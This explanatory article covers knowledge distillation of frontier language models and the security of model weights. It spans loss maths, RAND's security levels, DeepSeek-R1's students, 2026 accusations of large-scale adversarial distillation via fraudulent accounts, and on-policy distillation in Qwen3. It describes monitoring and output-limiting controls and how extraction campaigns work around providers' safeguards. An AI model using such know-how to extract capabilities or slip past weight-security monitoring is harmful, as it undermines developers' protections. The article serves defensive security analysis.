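# Distilling frontier models into smaller models inside AI companies, and the security of the weights

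## What distillation is and why it bears on the security of model weights

Knowledge distillation is a way of training a small neural network to behave like a large one. The large network, called the teacher, processes text or images, and the small network, called the student, learns to produce the same outputs. AI companies distil their largest models because a good student answers faster than the teacher, costs less per answer and can sometimes run on a phone.

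The same companies try to keep the large model's weights secret. Weights are the numbers that a network adjusts during training. They hold what the training run produced, so anyone with a copy of the file and enough computers to run it has the model. Distillation complicates this secrecy because it means running the large model over very big datasets, often for a team that has no other need for access to the weights. How much it complicates secrecy depends partly on whether the team can work through an interface that returns only text or probabilities, and also on whether the student becomes capable enough to need the same level of protection as the teacher.

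### Logits, probabilities and the distillation loss

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is a setting called temperature, normally 1. Software draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

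Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already shown that one small model could acquire what a large group of models had learned when Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave the technique its name and usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. The paper describes a network's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. It notes that people tend to identify this knowledge with the parameter values, which makes it hard to see how a model could change its form and keep its knowledge. Securing the weights therefore does not fully secure the mapping, because every answer the model gives reveals a little of it.

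The wrong answers disclose a surprising amount. A classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot, and the ratio carries information about how the classifier generalises. So the student trains on the teacher's whole set of probabilities, the "soft targets", as well as or instead of the single right answer. The standard measure of how far the student is from the teacher is the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, or forward KL:

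KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where p is the teacher's distribution and q the student's. "Forward" means that the teacher's probabilities do the weighting. Take a vocabulary of three tokens, a teacher with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and a student with (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The three terms are 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.236, 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) = −0.081 and 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = −0.069. They add up to about 0.085 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The sum is zero only when the two distributions match. Hinton and colleagues wrote their loss as a cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, which is larger than the KL by an amount that depends on the teacher alone, so both losses push the student in exactly the same direction. At temperature 1 the push on each of the student's logits is the gradient qᵢ − pᵢ, here (−0.2, +0.1, +0.1). Training moves against the gradient, so the first logit rises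 and the other two fall by half as much. In a language model this happens at every token position of the training text.

Temperature matters when the teacher is nearly always right. The teacher might give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. That difference is useful to the student, but probabilities so small barely affect the loss. Raising the temperature, T, flattens the distribution and makes them larger. At T = 2, the teacher's (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) becomes roughly (0.52, 0.28, 0.20). The student trains at the same raised temperature and uses T = 1 after training.

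Hinton and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets at a temperature of 20, it made 74 errors, closing about nine-tenths of the gap. In a speech-recognition test, a single student model kept more than 80 per cent of the accuracy gained by averaging ten models.

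In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the data used for distillation. The student made 206 test errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 test 3s. Most of the errors arose because the student's bias against answering "3" was set too high. Once the researchers corrected it, the student got 98.6 per cent of the 3s right, despite having had none in its training data. They chose the correction to suit the test set, which inflates the figure, and a digit classifier is very different from a frontier language model. Still, the student acquired an ability that its own training examples did not display, through the probabilities the teacher assigned to images of other digits. Filtering the distillation data may therefore fail to keep a dangerous skill out of a student.

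### Four grades of access to the teacher

How much of this signal the student gets depends on what the distillation team can obtain from the teacher. There are four useful grades.

| Grade of access | What the team receives | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling interface | Text generated by the teacher | One token per position, treated as the right answer |
| Scoring interface | The teacher's probability for each token of a text the team supplies | One number per position, for the token that is already there |
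| Logit interface | Probabilities or logits for many or all possible next tokens | The teacher's distribution, hence the forward KL itself |
| Raw weight access | The parameters and the internal activations | All of the above, plus targets from inside the network and a possible starting point for the student's own weights |

The sampling interface gives by far the least information per token, but the gradient it gives the student is correct on average. In the three-token example, if the teacher writes the first token, the student treats that token as certain, and the gradient on its logits is (−0.5, +0.3, +0.2). If the teacher writes the second token, the gradient is (+0.5, −0.7, +0.2), and if the third, (+0.5, +0.3, −0.8). Weighted by the tokens' probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, these average (−0.2, +0.1, +0.1), which matches the gradient from the full distribution. The gradients from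 sampled text are noisier, though. Hinton and colleagues note that soft targets with high entropy give much more information per training case, with much less variance in the gradient. For matching next-token probabilities, the choice between text and logits is therefore mainly a question of how much data and computing the company is willing to use.

A scoring interface suits a different arrangement, in which the student generates the text and the teacher only scores it. The team has the student's probability q for each token and requests the teacher's probability p. Averaging log(q/p) over the student's text gives an estimate of the KL with the roles exchanged, Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ), which is about 0.092 nats in the example. This reverse KL penalises the student for generating text that the teacher would be unlikely to generate. In principle, a team could also rebuild the teacher's full distribution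 by requesting the probability of every token in the vocabulary, but with many thousands of tokens this is hardly practical.

Training a student with the loss defined above requires only the teacher's logits. Access to the raw weights helps only with methods that use the network's internals, such as training the student to reproduce the teacher's internal activations (hidden-state matching) or building the student from a subset of the teacher's parameters.

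Outsiders also distil models, though they rarely get beyond the first grade of access, in which they see only the teacher's text. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, separates authorised from adversarial distillation. Authorised distillation happens inside one company or under a permissive licence for an open model. In adversarial distillation, malicious actors gain covert or indirect access to a teacher's outputs and train on them, often in breach of the developer's terms. The two differ in permission and purpose but hardly in technique, and the Forum concedes that each adversarial method it lists has benign uses, which makes detection difficult. It worries that adversarial distillation copies a model's capabilities without its safety measures. The fact that anyone runs unauthorised campaigns with only text is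 at least a hint that text carries a good deal of the teacher's capability.

### What a thief gains, and RAND's five levels

A thief who takes a model's weights gets the original, while a distiller working from its outputs gets an approximation and has to pay for a training run. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Once somebody has the model, generating a thousand tokens costs an estimated half a cent or less. Apart from computers, the thief needs only the model's architecture, which might be inferable from the weights. The developer's monitoring and usage restrictions don't apply to the stolen copy, and nobody can recall it.

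Weights are also the part of an AI system that a company has the best chance of protecting, because it can put them on a few secured servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with research ideas, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies to define five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should probably stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop professional but opportunistic attackers. SL3 should stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders such as a disgruntled employee. SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hackers and intelligence agencies, which can mount more than a hundred such operations a year. SL5 should stop the handful of operations that the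 most capable states give top priority. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on the protection of internal models, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3 today.

### What the levels require of anyone who uses the weights

The basic rule at SL3 is that even authorised users work with the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and cannot read the file directly. RAND offers three ways to do this and lets security teams add others.

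One safeguard is a set of functions that the security team has reviewed and certified as difficult to abuse. For ordinary use, a function takes text and returns tokens or logits. For fine-tuning, trusted researchers get two functions. The first takes embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the network) and returns the final layer's output, and the second takes gradients for the final layer and returns gradients for the inputs. The certification has to be strict because even a function that returns a single weight by its index would let a user extract every weight by calling it repeatedly.

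Another arrangement lets authorised users run any code beside the weights but caps the total data that comes out, for example at less than 1 per cent of the weights' size per year. The last lets engineers handle the weights freely on an isolated network, with no outside connections, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. RAND adds that many existing workflows, including popular debugging and interpretability software, satisfy none of the three arrangements because they give full access to the weights.

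The certified functions matter most for distillation. "Tokens or logits" covers both the sampling and logit interfaces, and a scoring function would reveal less than logits do. SL3, as RAND describes it, can therefore accommodate every level of access short of raw weights. A team has reason to move towards the more dangerous arrangements only if it matches hidden states on the inner layers or makes the student by cutting down the teacher.

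The monitoring rules, however, complicate in-house distillation. At SL3 the company should detect and block queries that look like attempts at distillation, including queries in anomalous amounts. Its automated monitors should also detect large volumes of output that no human could read as text. An in-house job that collects logits over a huge dataset fits both descriptions. For sufficiently capable models, RAND also says there should be no separate interface that escapes the monitoring, so the company cannot give its distillation team one. It has to configure the monitors to recognise the job as legitimate.

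At SL4, the critical protections can no longer rely on software assurances. The weights sit in a protected setup, which can be anything from a single device to a whole data centre, and hardware such as low-bandwidth cable limits how fast data can leave it. This limit covers all continuous connections combined, whereas SL3 capped only the users running their own code. Every interface passes through specialised hardware that supports a simple set of requests for inference and, if necessary, training. RAND also suggests making small random changes to the outputs, such as adding noise to the log-probabilities. It intends the changes to leave legitimate use mostly unharmed, but a student model training on those log-probabilities is more exposed to the noise than a person reading the text.

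SL5 puts the weights on a completely isolated network, from which information leaves rarely, in small amounts and with the approval of several people. The alternative is a tamperproof device that runs inference and fine-tuning but cannot output the weights. RAND knew of no working device of this kind in 2024 and wrote that SL5 was not yet achievable.

Security researchers have since rewritten parts of this scheme. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) turns SL3 into 262 controls, adapted from a catalogue published by the US standards agency NIST, which a company should be able to implement in six to twelve months. RAND does not seem to have done the same for SL4, so the 2024 description still applies. A non-profit task force has written a preliminary draft for SL5, version 0.1, with security staff from frontier laboratories. The draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*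 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), places the weights in "weight enclaves" inside a larger network that itself has no outside connection. Training, inference and anything else that touches the weights happens in an enclave, which runs only tested and signed code, and a physical bandwidth limit restricts how much data can leave. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 facility that engineers could build with proven technology, but only for running trained models, with fixed software and limited connectivity. RAND recommends it for uses such as national security and emergency response. It would be a poor fit for a company that develops new students every few months.

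### How many people

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts that number aggressively, for instance to the low tens. Others replied that such a deep cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's SL3 benchmark sets looser limits than the first group's figure: 100 people for running code under an output cap, 50 for the isolated network, and 20 for copying the weights.

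This disagreement is part of a wider one, in which opinions on the top two security levels ranged from the view that SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder a priority operation by a top state. The measures that most reduce productivity and collaboration were the most controversial, and limits on output rates caused a separate heated dispute.

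RAND argues that better interfaces ease the trade-off in limiting how many people have access to the weights, and distillation is a good example. The caps apply to people with flexible access, so a team that only submits text and collects tokens or logits doesn't count towards them. A company could therefore adopt the strictest experts' limit of thirty people and still have a distillation group of any size, provided that nobody in the group needs inner activations or a copy of the weights.

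### Why distillation is a hard test

Most people who use a frontier model need to move little data across the security boundary around it. A customer needs a few pages of text at a time. An interpretability researcher needs activations, but can study them in an isolated room and take out only a conclusion. Most distillation methods don't require the parameters, so a distillation team is well suited to a restricted interface. But the team needs output in bulk, which the higher security levels limit.

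The rationing that Thiergart and colleagues describe assumes that the protected model is substantially larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. If it is not, the company needs other controls. They suggest two ways to save bandwidth. A company can strip outputs down before they leave, for example by removing the "thinking" tokens that a model writes before its answer. That would hurt distillation badly, since this reasoning is among the most valuable things a teacher produces; the Frontier Model Forum ranks its extraction among the most urgent forms of adversarial distillation. Or the company can move the system that needs large amounts of data into the enclave, so that the teacher's outputs never cross the boundary. The student's training code would then have to be tested and signed before each deployment, and interactive coding would not be possible, which would burden researchers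 who change their scripts daily. Moving the work inside would also help protect the stored distillation dataset, which is a large collection of the teacher's outputs. Thiergart and colleagues count a protected model's outputs among the assets to defend because an adversary could distil from them.

In either case, the company must store the finished student somewhere. The draft standard keeps "lower-risk models" outside the enclaves and leaves each company to set the capability threshold above which a model needs SL5 protection. A capable student would also be harder to protect with RAND's output limits, which work because frontier weights run to terabytes and would take years to leak through a narrow channel. A student's file may be a small fraction of that size. RAND acknowledged in 2024 that limiting the rate of output may no longer be workable if much smaller models gain capabilities whose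 spread would be dangerous.

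## Learning from text alone in DeepSeek-R1 and in unauthorised distillation

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much a student model can learn from its teacher's text alone. It collected about 800,000 examples from its own large models and fine-tuned six much smaller models on them, without using logits or internal activations. DeepSeek owned the teacher and could have used its weights, but an interface for sampling the teacher's text would have been enough.

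DeepSeek published the procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out its working at length, in a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before it answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls R1 the clearest documentation of how to turn a base model into a reasoning model.

### How DeepSeek generated and filtered the text

R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it largely by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems, software checks the results, and training makes successful attempts more likely. After the first main stage of RL, the team used the partly trained model to build a dataset. The team sampled several responses to each of a large set of reasoning problems, mostly in maths and coding, and kept only the correct ones. Simple rules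 could check many responses, for instance by running a program against test cases. For others, an older model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the response against a reference answer. The team also discarded responses that were hard to read because they mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 examples.

About 200,000 more cover writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. Many came from V3's existing training data, and V3 also generated a chain of thought for some of them.

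The reasoning text that the students trained on came from an intermediate version of R1, and R1 itself later trained on the same 800,000 examples, so saying that the students learned from R1 is slightly imprecise.

Filtering also changes what a student copies. Sampled text stands in for the teacher's full distribution only if the team keeps everything the teacher generates. Once the team discards the failures, the student trains towards a different distribution:

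p(y | x, correct) = p(y | x) / P(correct | x) for correct responses y, and 0 for all others

Here x is the problem and P(correct | x) is the share of the teacher's attempts that succeed. Even if the teacher solves a problem in only 40 per cent of its attempts, every example left after filtering shows a successful one. On problems with checkable answers, the student therefore learns from better examples than the teacher's ordinary output. The team needs an answer key to filter the attempts, but no further access to the teacher.

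The finished dataset has 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. Maths and code make up three-quarters of the examples and 92 per cent of the tokens. Generating the data took about 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. On the same basis, the RL for R1 and its experimental predecessor, R1-Zero, cost $284,000, excluding the cost of the base model both were built on.

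### The students' scores

DeepSeek started from open models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3 families and fine-tuned them in the ordinary way on two or three passes through the dataset. Training on text was convenient because the three companies' models divide text into tokens differently, so R1's probabilities would not have matched the students' vocabularies.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved per attempt. AIME is a maths competition for American high-school students, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench uses problems from programming contests.

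| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| R1's own base model, fine-tuned on the same text | 78.1 | 71.2 | 64.6 |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, Llama 8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
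| Qwen 32B with RL and no teacher | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 32B student has about a twentieth of R1's parameters and scores roughly nine-tenths as high on AIME. Today's frontier models are far ahead of R1, so the gap between teacher and student is more useful than the absolute scores. The students could probably score higher, because DeepSeek did not train them with RL, which it expected to improve them substantially. However, contamination may have inflated the scores. DeepSeek removed training text that overlapped with the tests, but it acknowledges that its filter cannot catch paraphrases, and it had no control over what the Qwen and Llama models had already been trained on.

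The obvious alternative to distillation is to apply RL directly to the small model. DeepSeek tried this on Qwen2.5-32B, the same base it used for the 32B student. The run lasted more than 10,000 steps, each with 16 attempts at 32 problems, for a total of over five million attempts. The resulting model scored 25 points lower than the distilled student on AIME and also did worse on every other benchmark in the comparison. DeepSeek's earlier RL experiments with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters had gone worse. The responses grew longer and more repetitive, and accuracy didn't improve meaningfully. RL can only reinforce a good solution after the model has found one, and a small model presumably finds fewer.

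This comparison covered only one RL recipe and one distillation run, so it doesn't prove that distillation always beats RL on small models. But Alibaba made a similar choice for its Qwen3 family. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, only the larger Qwen3 models went through a full recipe like R1's. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes how the 8B model skipped RL and learned to reason from a 235B teacher. The 8B model's training combined text from the teacher with on-policy distillation, which also needs the teacher's scores, so its results can't be credited to text alone.

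### Why the trace matters more than the answer

DeepSeek's 800,000 texts provided the 32B model with the teacher's reasoning from problem to answer, which five million attempts checked against an answer key did not provide. The teacher can't have contributed the final answers to the maths problems, because DeepSeek already had those and used them to filter the texts.

One reason is the amount of training signal. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which is at most ten bits of information, but the maths examples in the dataset average 6,094 tokens, and the student receives a training signal at every token.

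The trace also makes the task easier to learn. A model that answers immediately must do all the work in a single pass through its network, whereas one that writes out intermediate results can use each result in the next step. The student therefore has to learn many small steps instead of one large one. This should help a small network most, since it can do less in a single pass.

Traces also contain mistakes and corrections. While R1-Zero was training by RL alone, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent in its output. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that human-written solutions often leave out this kind of reflection and checking. Training on the traces gives a student model examples of how to recover from mistakes, which a polished proof would not show.

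A clean test would be to train the same student twice on the same problems, once with traces and once with answers alone. The RL comparison comes close, since the RL run used the answers without a teacher's traces, but the problems and the training method also differed. Developers' behaviour also suggests that traces are valuable for training. Many American companies hide their models' chains of thought to stop competitors training on them, according to another paper called *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Competitors have apparently tried to obtain the traces anyway.

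### What American companies reported in 2026

The largest body of outside evidence comes from companies that say others distilled their models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, which it says wanted Claude's skill at coding and at using software tools over many steps. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Moonshot AI's more than 3.4 million exchanges covered tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision and operating a computer, and it later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

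DeepSeek's share was much smaller, at a little over 150,000 exchanges. Anthropic says that these exchanges targeted reasoning, and that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric so that the grades could serve as rewards in RL. Learning from grades goes beyond imitation because the student can find solutions that the teacher never wrote, and each grade is only a few tokens of text.

OpenAI made a similar accusation in February 2026, in a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives. According to the letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, Chinese actors had moved beyond extracting chains of thought to pipelines that combined synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and RL-style training on preferences. Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts to extract chains of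 thought, but CNAS notes that Google did not say who was behind the campaign. Lawfare reports that Anthropic then accused Alibaba of a larger effort between 22 April and 5 June, with more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts and 28.8 million exchanges.

The US government has accepted the companies' account. On 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation in a memorandum, NSTM-4. The administration promised to help companies identify the campaigns, build defences and find ways to punish offenders, according to AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). On 22 April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a bill to publicly list the entities responsible and authorise sanctions against them, as Just Security's *From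 Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains. The IAPS policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that NSTM-4 still needs specific accountability mechanisms and should address access to advanced chips.

In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and say the Chinese government was probably aware of it. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, they also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable to train Kimi K3, one of the most advanced Chinese models. If so, Kimi K3 is a far stronger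 example of learning from text than any of R1's students, although nobody outside Moonshot can say how much of its ability came from Claude.

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies suggest providers limit the depth of reasoning that suspected distillers receive, vary the responses, or switch them to a weaker model without telling them. These measures make the text less useful as training data. If a company's own monitors wrongly flagged an in-house distillation job as an attack, that team's data would also suffer, and the team might not find out until the student model performed worse than expected.

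### How much the campaigns prove

These claims come from competitors of the accused companies and from a government competing with China over technology. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered a request for comment when Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* appeared. In that article, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence called the capability gains "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company could not quantify them precisely. The practice extends beyond China. Engadget notes that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models.

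The volume of text is uncertain as well. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges amount to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, and concludes that even a third of this would exceed R1's fine-tuning dataset by orders of magnitude. That seems overstated, because a third of the estimate is 12 to 31 times the 4.3 billion tokens calculated from DeepSeek's own figures (CNAS uses a higher estimate of 6.4 billion, from the research group Epoch AI). DeepSeek also accounted for only 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges. At Lambert's average length, these come to between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, less than the dataset DeepSeek generated for itself.

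R1's origins are in dispute. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek used American models to train R1 and V3. *DeepSeek-R1* states that the base model's training data consisted only of ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which happened to contain answers from OpenAI's models. It adds that DeepSeek did not deliberately include synthetic text from OpenAI in the final phase of pre-training. These statements cover only pre-training, so they don't rule out the use of American models' outputs later. If the agencies are right, the small models distilled from R1 were trained on the output of a model that was itself trained on other models' output.

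Measuring the effect of distillation directly would require training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, and CNAS points out that analysts have neither the model nor the data. CNAS instead reasons that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would not keep paying for something that didn't work. This inference is reasonable, but it supports only the claim that the text is worth having and provides little evidence about which abilities a model gains from it.

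### Whether text carries general ability

Sceptics argue that a student trained on text learns the teacher's style and a few well-practised skills, but not its general ability. The US government partly agrees. Michael Kratsios, who signed NSTM-4, said that foreign distillers cannot reproduce the full capabilities of American models but produce similar models that they sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

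Some of the best evidence for the sceptics is in DeepSeek's own table. The smallest student gets three times GPT-4o's score on AIME, but it does much worse than GPT-4o on science questions and solves only about half as many programming problems. Anyone who judged it by competition maths would badly overrate it. The 32B student shows a milder version of the same pattern, trailing R1's base model, fine-tuned on the same text, by 5.5 points on AIME and 9.1 on the science questions. Nearly half the examples were about maths and only about 1 per cent about science, and much of the knowledge needed for science questions has to come from the student's own pre-training. DeepSeek reported the students' results only in maths, science and coding, so the table doesn't show how well they write or recall facts.

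CNAS describes something similar on a larger scale. Chinese models come closer to American ones on a software engineering benchmark than on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. This could be because coding skill is easier to extract than abstract reasoning, but it could equally be because Chinese companies used their limited computing power on skills that customers pay for.

The claim about manner fails for reasoning text, because a student can't get a competition answer right by sounding like R1. The claim about narrow skills is stronger, but it goes too far if it means that nothing spreads beyond the subjects in the dataset. Despite the few science examples, the distilled 32B model still scored 7 points higher on the science questions than the same base did after RL. Text is probably good at transferring ways of working and poor at transferring knowledge, and the student's base model probably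 determines how much use it can make of them. This is only slightly reassuring for security. A company that guards its weights because of a particular dangerous skill, such as finding software vulnerabilities, has to worry about narrow transfer as much as about general ability.

Safety training may transfer poorly. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* notes that R1 went through an RL stage with a reward model trained on 106,000 prompts whose responses were labelled safe or unsafe, while DeepSeek documents no such training for the students. An earlier version of R1, from before that stage, generated the students' reasoning text, so the text could not reflect the safety training. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum both worry that unauthorised distillation fails to transfer the safeguards, although text can also carry traits that no reader would notice. A company that distils its own model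 can repeat the safety training on the student.

### The stored text as something to guard

A company can keep a model's parameters from its own distillation team by giving the team only a sampling interface. But the team's job is to transfer the model's capabilities through that interface, and offline distillation collects the resulting outputs in one place.

A thief who found that store would be better off than any outside distiller. It contains complete traces, which customers usually don't see, and the company has already paid for the prompts, checked the answers and discarded the failures. The thief needs no accounts that the provider could close, and the theft may be quick, since R1's whole dataset would be about 17 gigabytes at four bytes a token. To train a model on the stolen data, the thief needs an open base model and ordinary fine-tuning, which is all that DeepSeek used.

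The store should be protected better than the student it produced, because the same text can train a larger student later. In an extreme case, DeepSeek fine-tuned R1's own base model on the 800,000 examples, and the result came within two points of the finished R1 on AIME, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. It did worse on general conversation and competitive programming, where the last stage of RL added more. A thief would rarely have such a suitable base model, but open models keep improving, so the store could become more useful after the theft.

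The rejected responses need protecting too, since a failed attempt can contain pages of sound reasoning before the error. A company can delete the whole store of responses after the training run and generate a new one for the next student model, which would have cost DeepSeek about $10,000.

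## Scoring the student's own text in Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek's small models learned from text that a much larger model had generated. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text instead, and the teacher only assigns a probability to each token. Alibaba finished training its small Qwen3 models this way in 2025, at about a tenth of the cost of reinforcement learning (RL), and Xiaomi and DeepSeek have since used the method to merge several specialised teachers into one model. The simplest form needs only one number per token from the teacher, but the teacher has to keep scoring text throughout training.

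### One step of training

The procedure below follows the code in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by an American AI company. The team gives the student a prompt, lets it generate a response and records the probability q that the student assigned to each token. It then sends the whole text to the teacher, which processes it in a single pass and returns its own probability p for each of the same tokens. Every token of the response now has a training signal:

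signal = log p(teacher) − log q(student)

The update makes the student more likely to generate that token in that context if the signal is positive, and less likely if it is negative. The team then prompts the updated student and repeats the cycle.

In the three-token example from earlier, the teacher's probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the student's are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The signals for the three tokens are ln(0.7/0.5) = +0.336, ln(0.2/0.3) = −0.405 and ln(0.1/0.2) = −0.693. The student generates the tokens, so the average signal is weighted by the student's probabilities and equals −0.092. This average is the negative of the reverse KL from earlier, Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ), so raising the average to zero makes the student match the teacher.

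A single update can move some logits in the wrong direction. If the student generates the third token, the update moves the three logits in proportion to (+0.35, +0.21, −0.55). This raises the second logit, although the student already gives that token too high a probability. Only the average over many samples, (+0.21, −0.09, −0.12), moves all three logits in the right direction. This noise shrinks as the student approaches the teacher, because every token's signal approaches zero.

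### Why the student's own mistakes are useful

A student trained on its teacher's text learns to continue that text, but once deployed it has to continue its own. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it ends up in a context its training didn't cover, where further mistakes are more likely. This problem is worst in long responses.

In *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) removed this mismatch by training the student on text it had generated itself. Their students had 77 million to 800 million parameters, and their teacher had about 3 billion. Averaged over the students, on-policy training improved news summarisation 2.1 times as much as older distillation methods did, translation 1.7 times as much and arithmetic 1.9 times as much. These models are tiny and the tasks are narrow, so the result by itself provides little evidence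 about frontier models.

In an example from Thinking Machines, a 4B student answered a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The 235B teacher gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning. It did not penalise the final answer, which was wrong but entirely predictable from the text before it. RL would have marked the whole response as a failure without locating the error.

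The method can't teach a student anything that never appears in the student's own responses. Agarwal and colleagues therefore started with students that could already generate adequate text. Thinking Machines points out that when a student lacks knowledge of a subject, the probability of the right tokens may start at zero, which leaves nothing for reverse KL to reinforce. Companies usually train the student on the teacher's text first, so a complete pipeline needs an interface for sampling from the teacher as well as one for scoring the student's text.

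Reverse KL also narrows the student's output, because it barely penalises leaving out some of the teacher's good alternatives. Agarwal and colleagues found that reverse KL often improved quality and reduced variety, and that the best choice of loss depended on the task.

### Qwen3's comparison with reinforcement learning

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's team distilled six small models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. The students first trained on text from the teachers. They then generated their own responses, and the team aligned their logits with those of a 32B or 235B teacher. The word "logits" suggests that the team used more than one number per token, but the report doesn't specify how many, or which direction of KL divergence the team minimised.

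The team also ran RL from the same starting point, which allows a direct comparison. Thinking Machines reprints the results:

| Measure | Teacher's text only | Followed by RL | Followed by on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| GPU-hours | Not reported | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Distillation raised competition maths scores by 19 points, compared with 13 for RL, and used a tenth of the computing. According to Alibaba's team, distilling logits also raised the share of problems that a small model solved at least once in 64 attempts. This is some evidence that the students learned to solve new problems, rather than only becoming more consistent on those they could already solve.

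The saving depends on already having the teacher. The 235B model needed its own RL run, which cost money and raised its AIME 2024 score from 70.1 to 85.1. A company that owns a frontier model has already paid for that training, so it has a strong financial reason to let its distillation team use the model.

Thinking Machines repeated the experiment with an 8B base model. Fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts with responses from another reasoning model brought it to 60 per cent on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised its score to 70 per cent. The company estimates that reaching 70 per cent by further fine-tuning on text would have taken about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computing. The lower figure assumes that the text already exists, and the higher one includes the computing needed to generate it.

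This estimate extrapolates a trend, since nobody ran the longer fine-tuning. The teacher was also no larger than the student. Thinking Machines used the finished Qwen3-8B as the teacher because it performed slightly better than the 32B model, but calculated the compute as if it had used the 32B model. The replication supports the claim that on-policy training is efficient, but it doesn't show a small student catching up with a large teacher.

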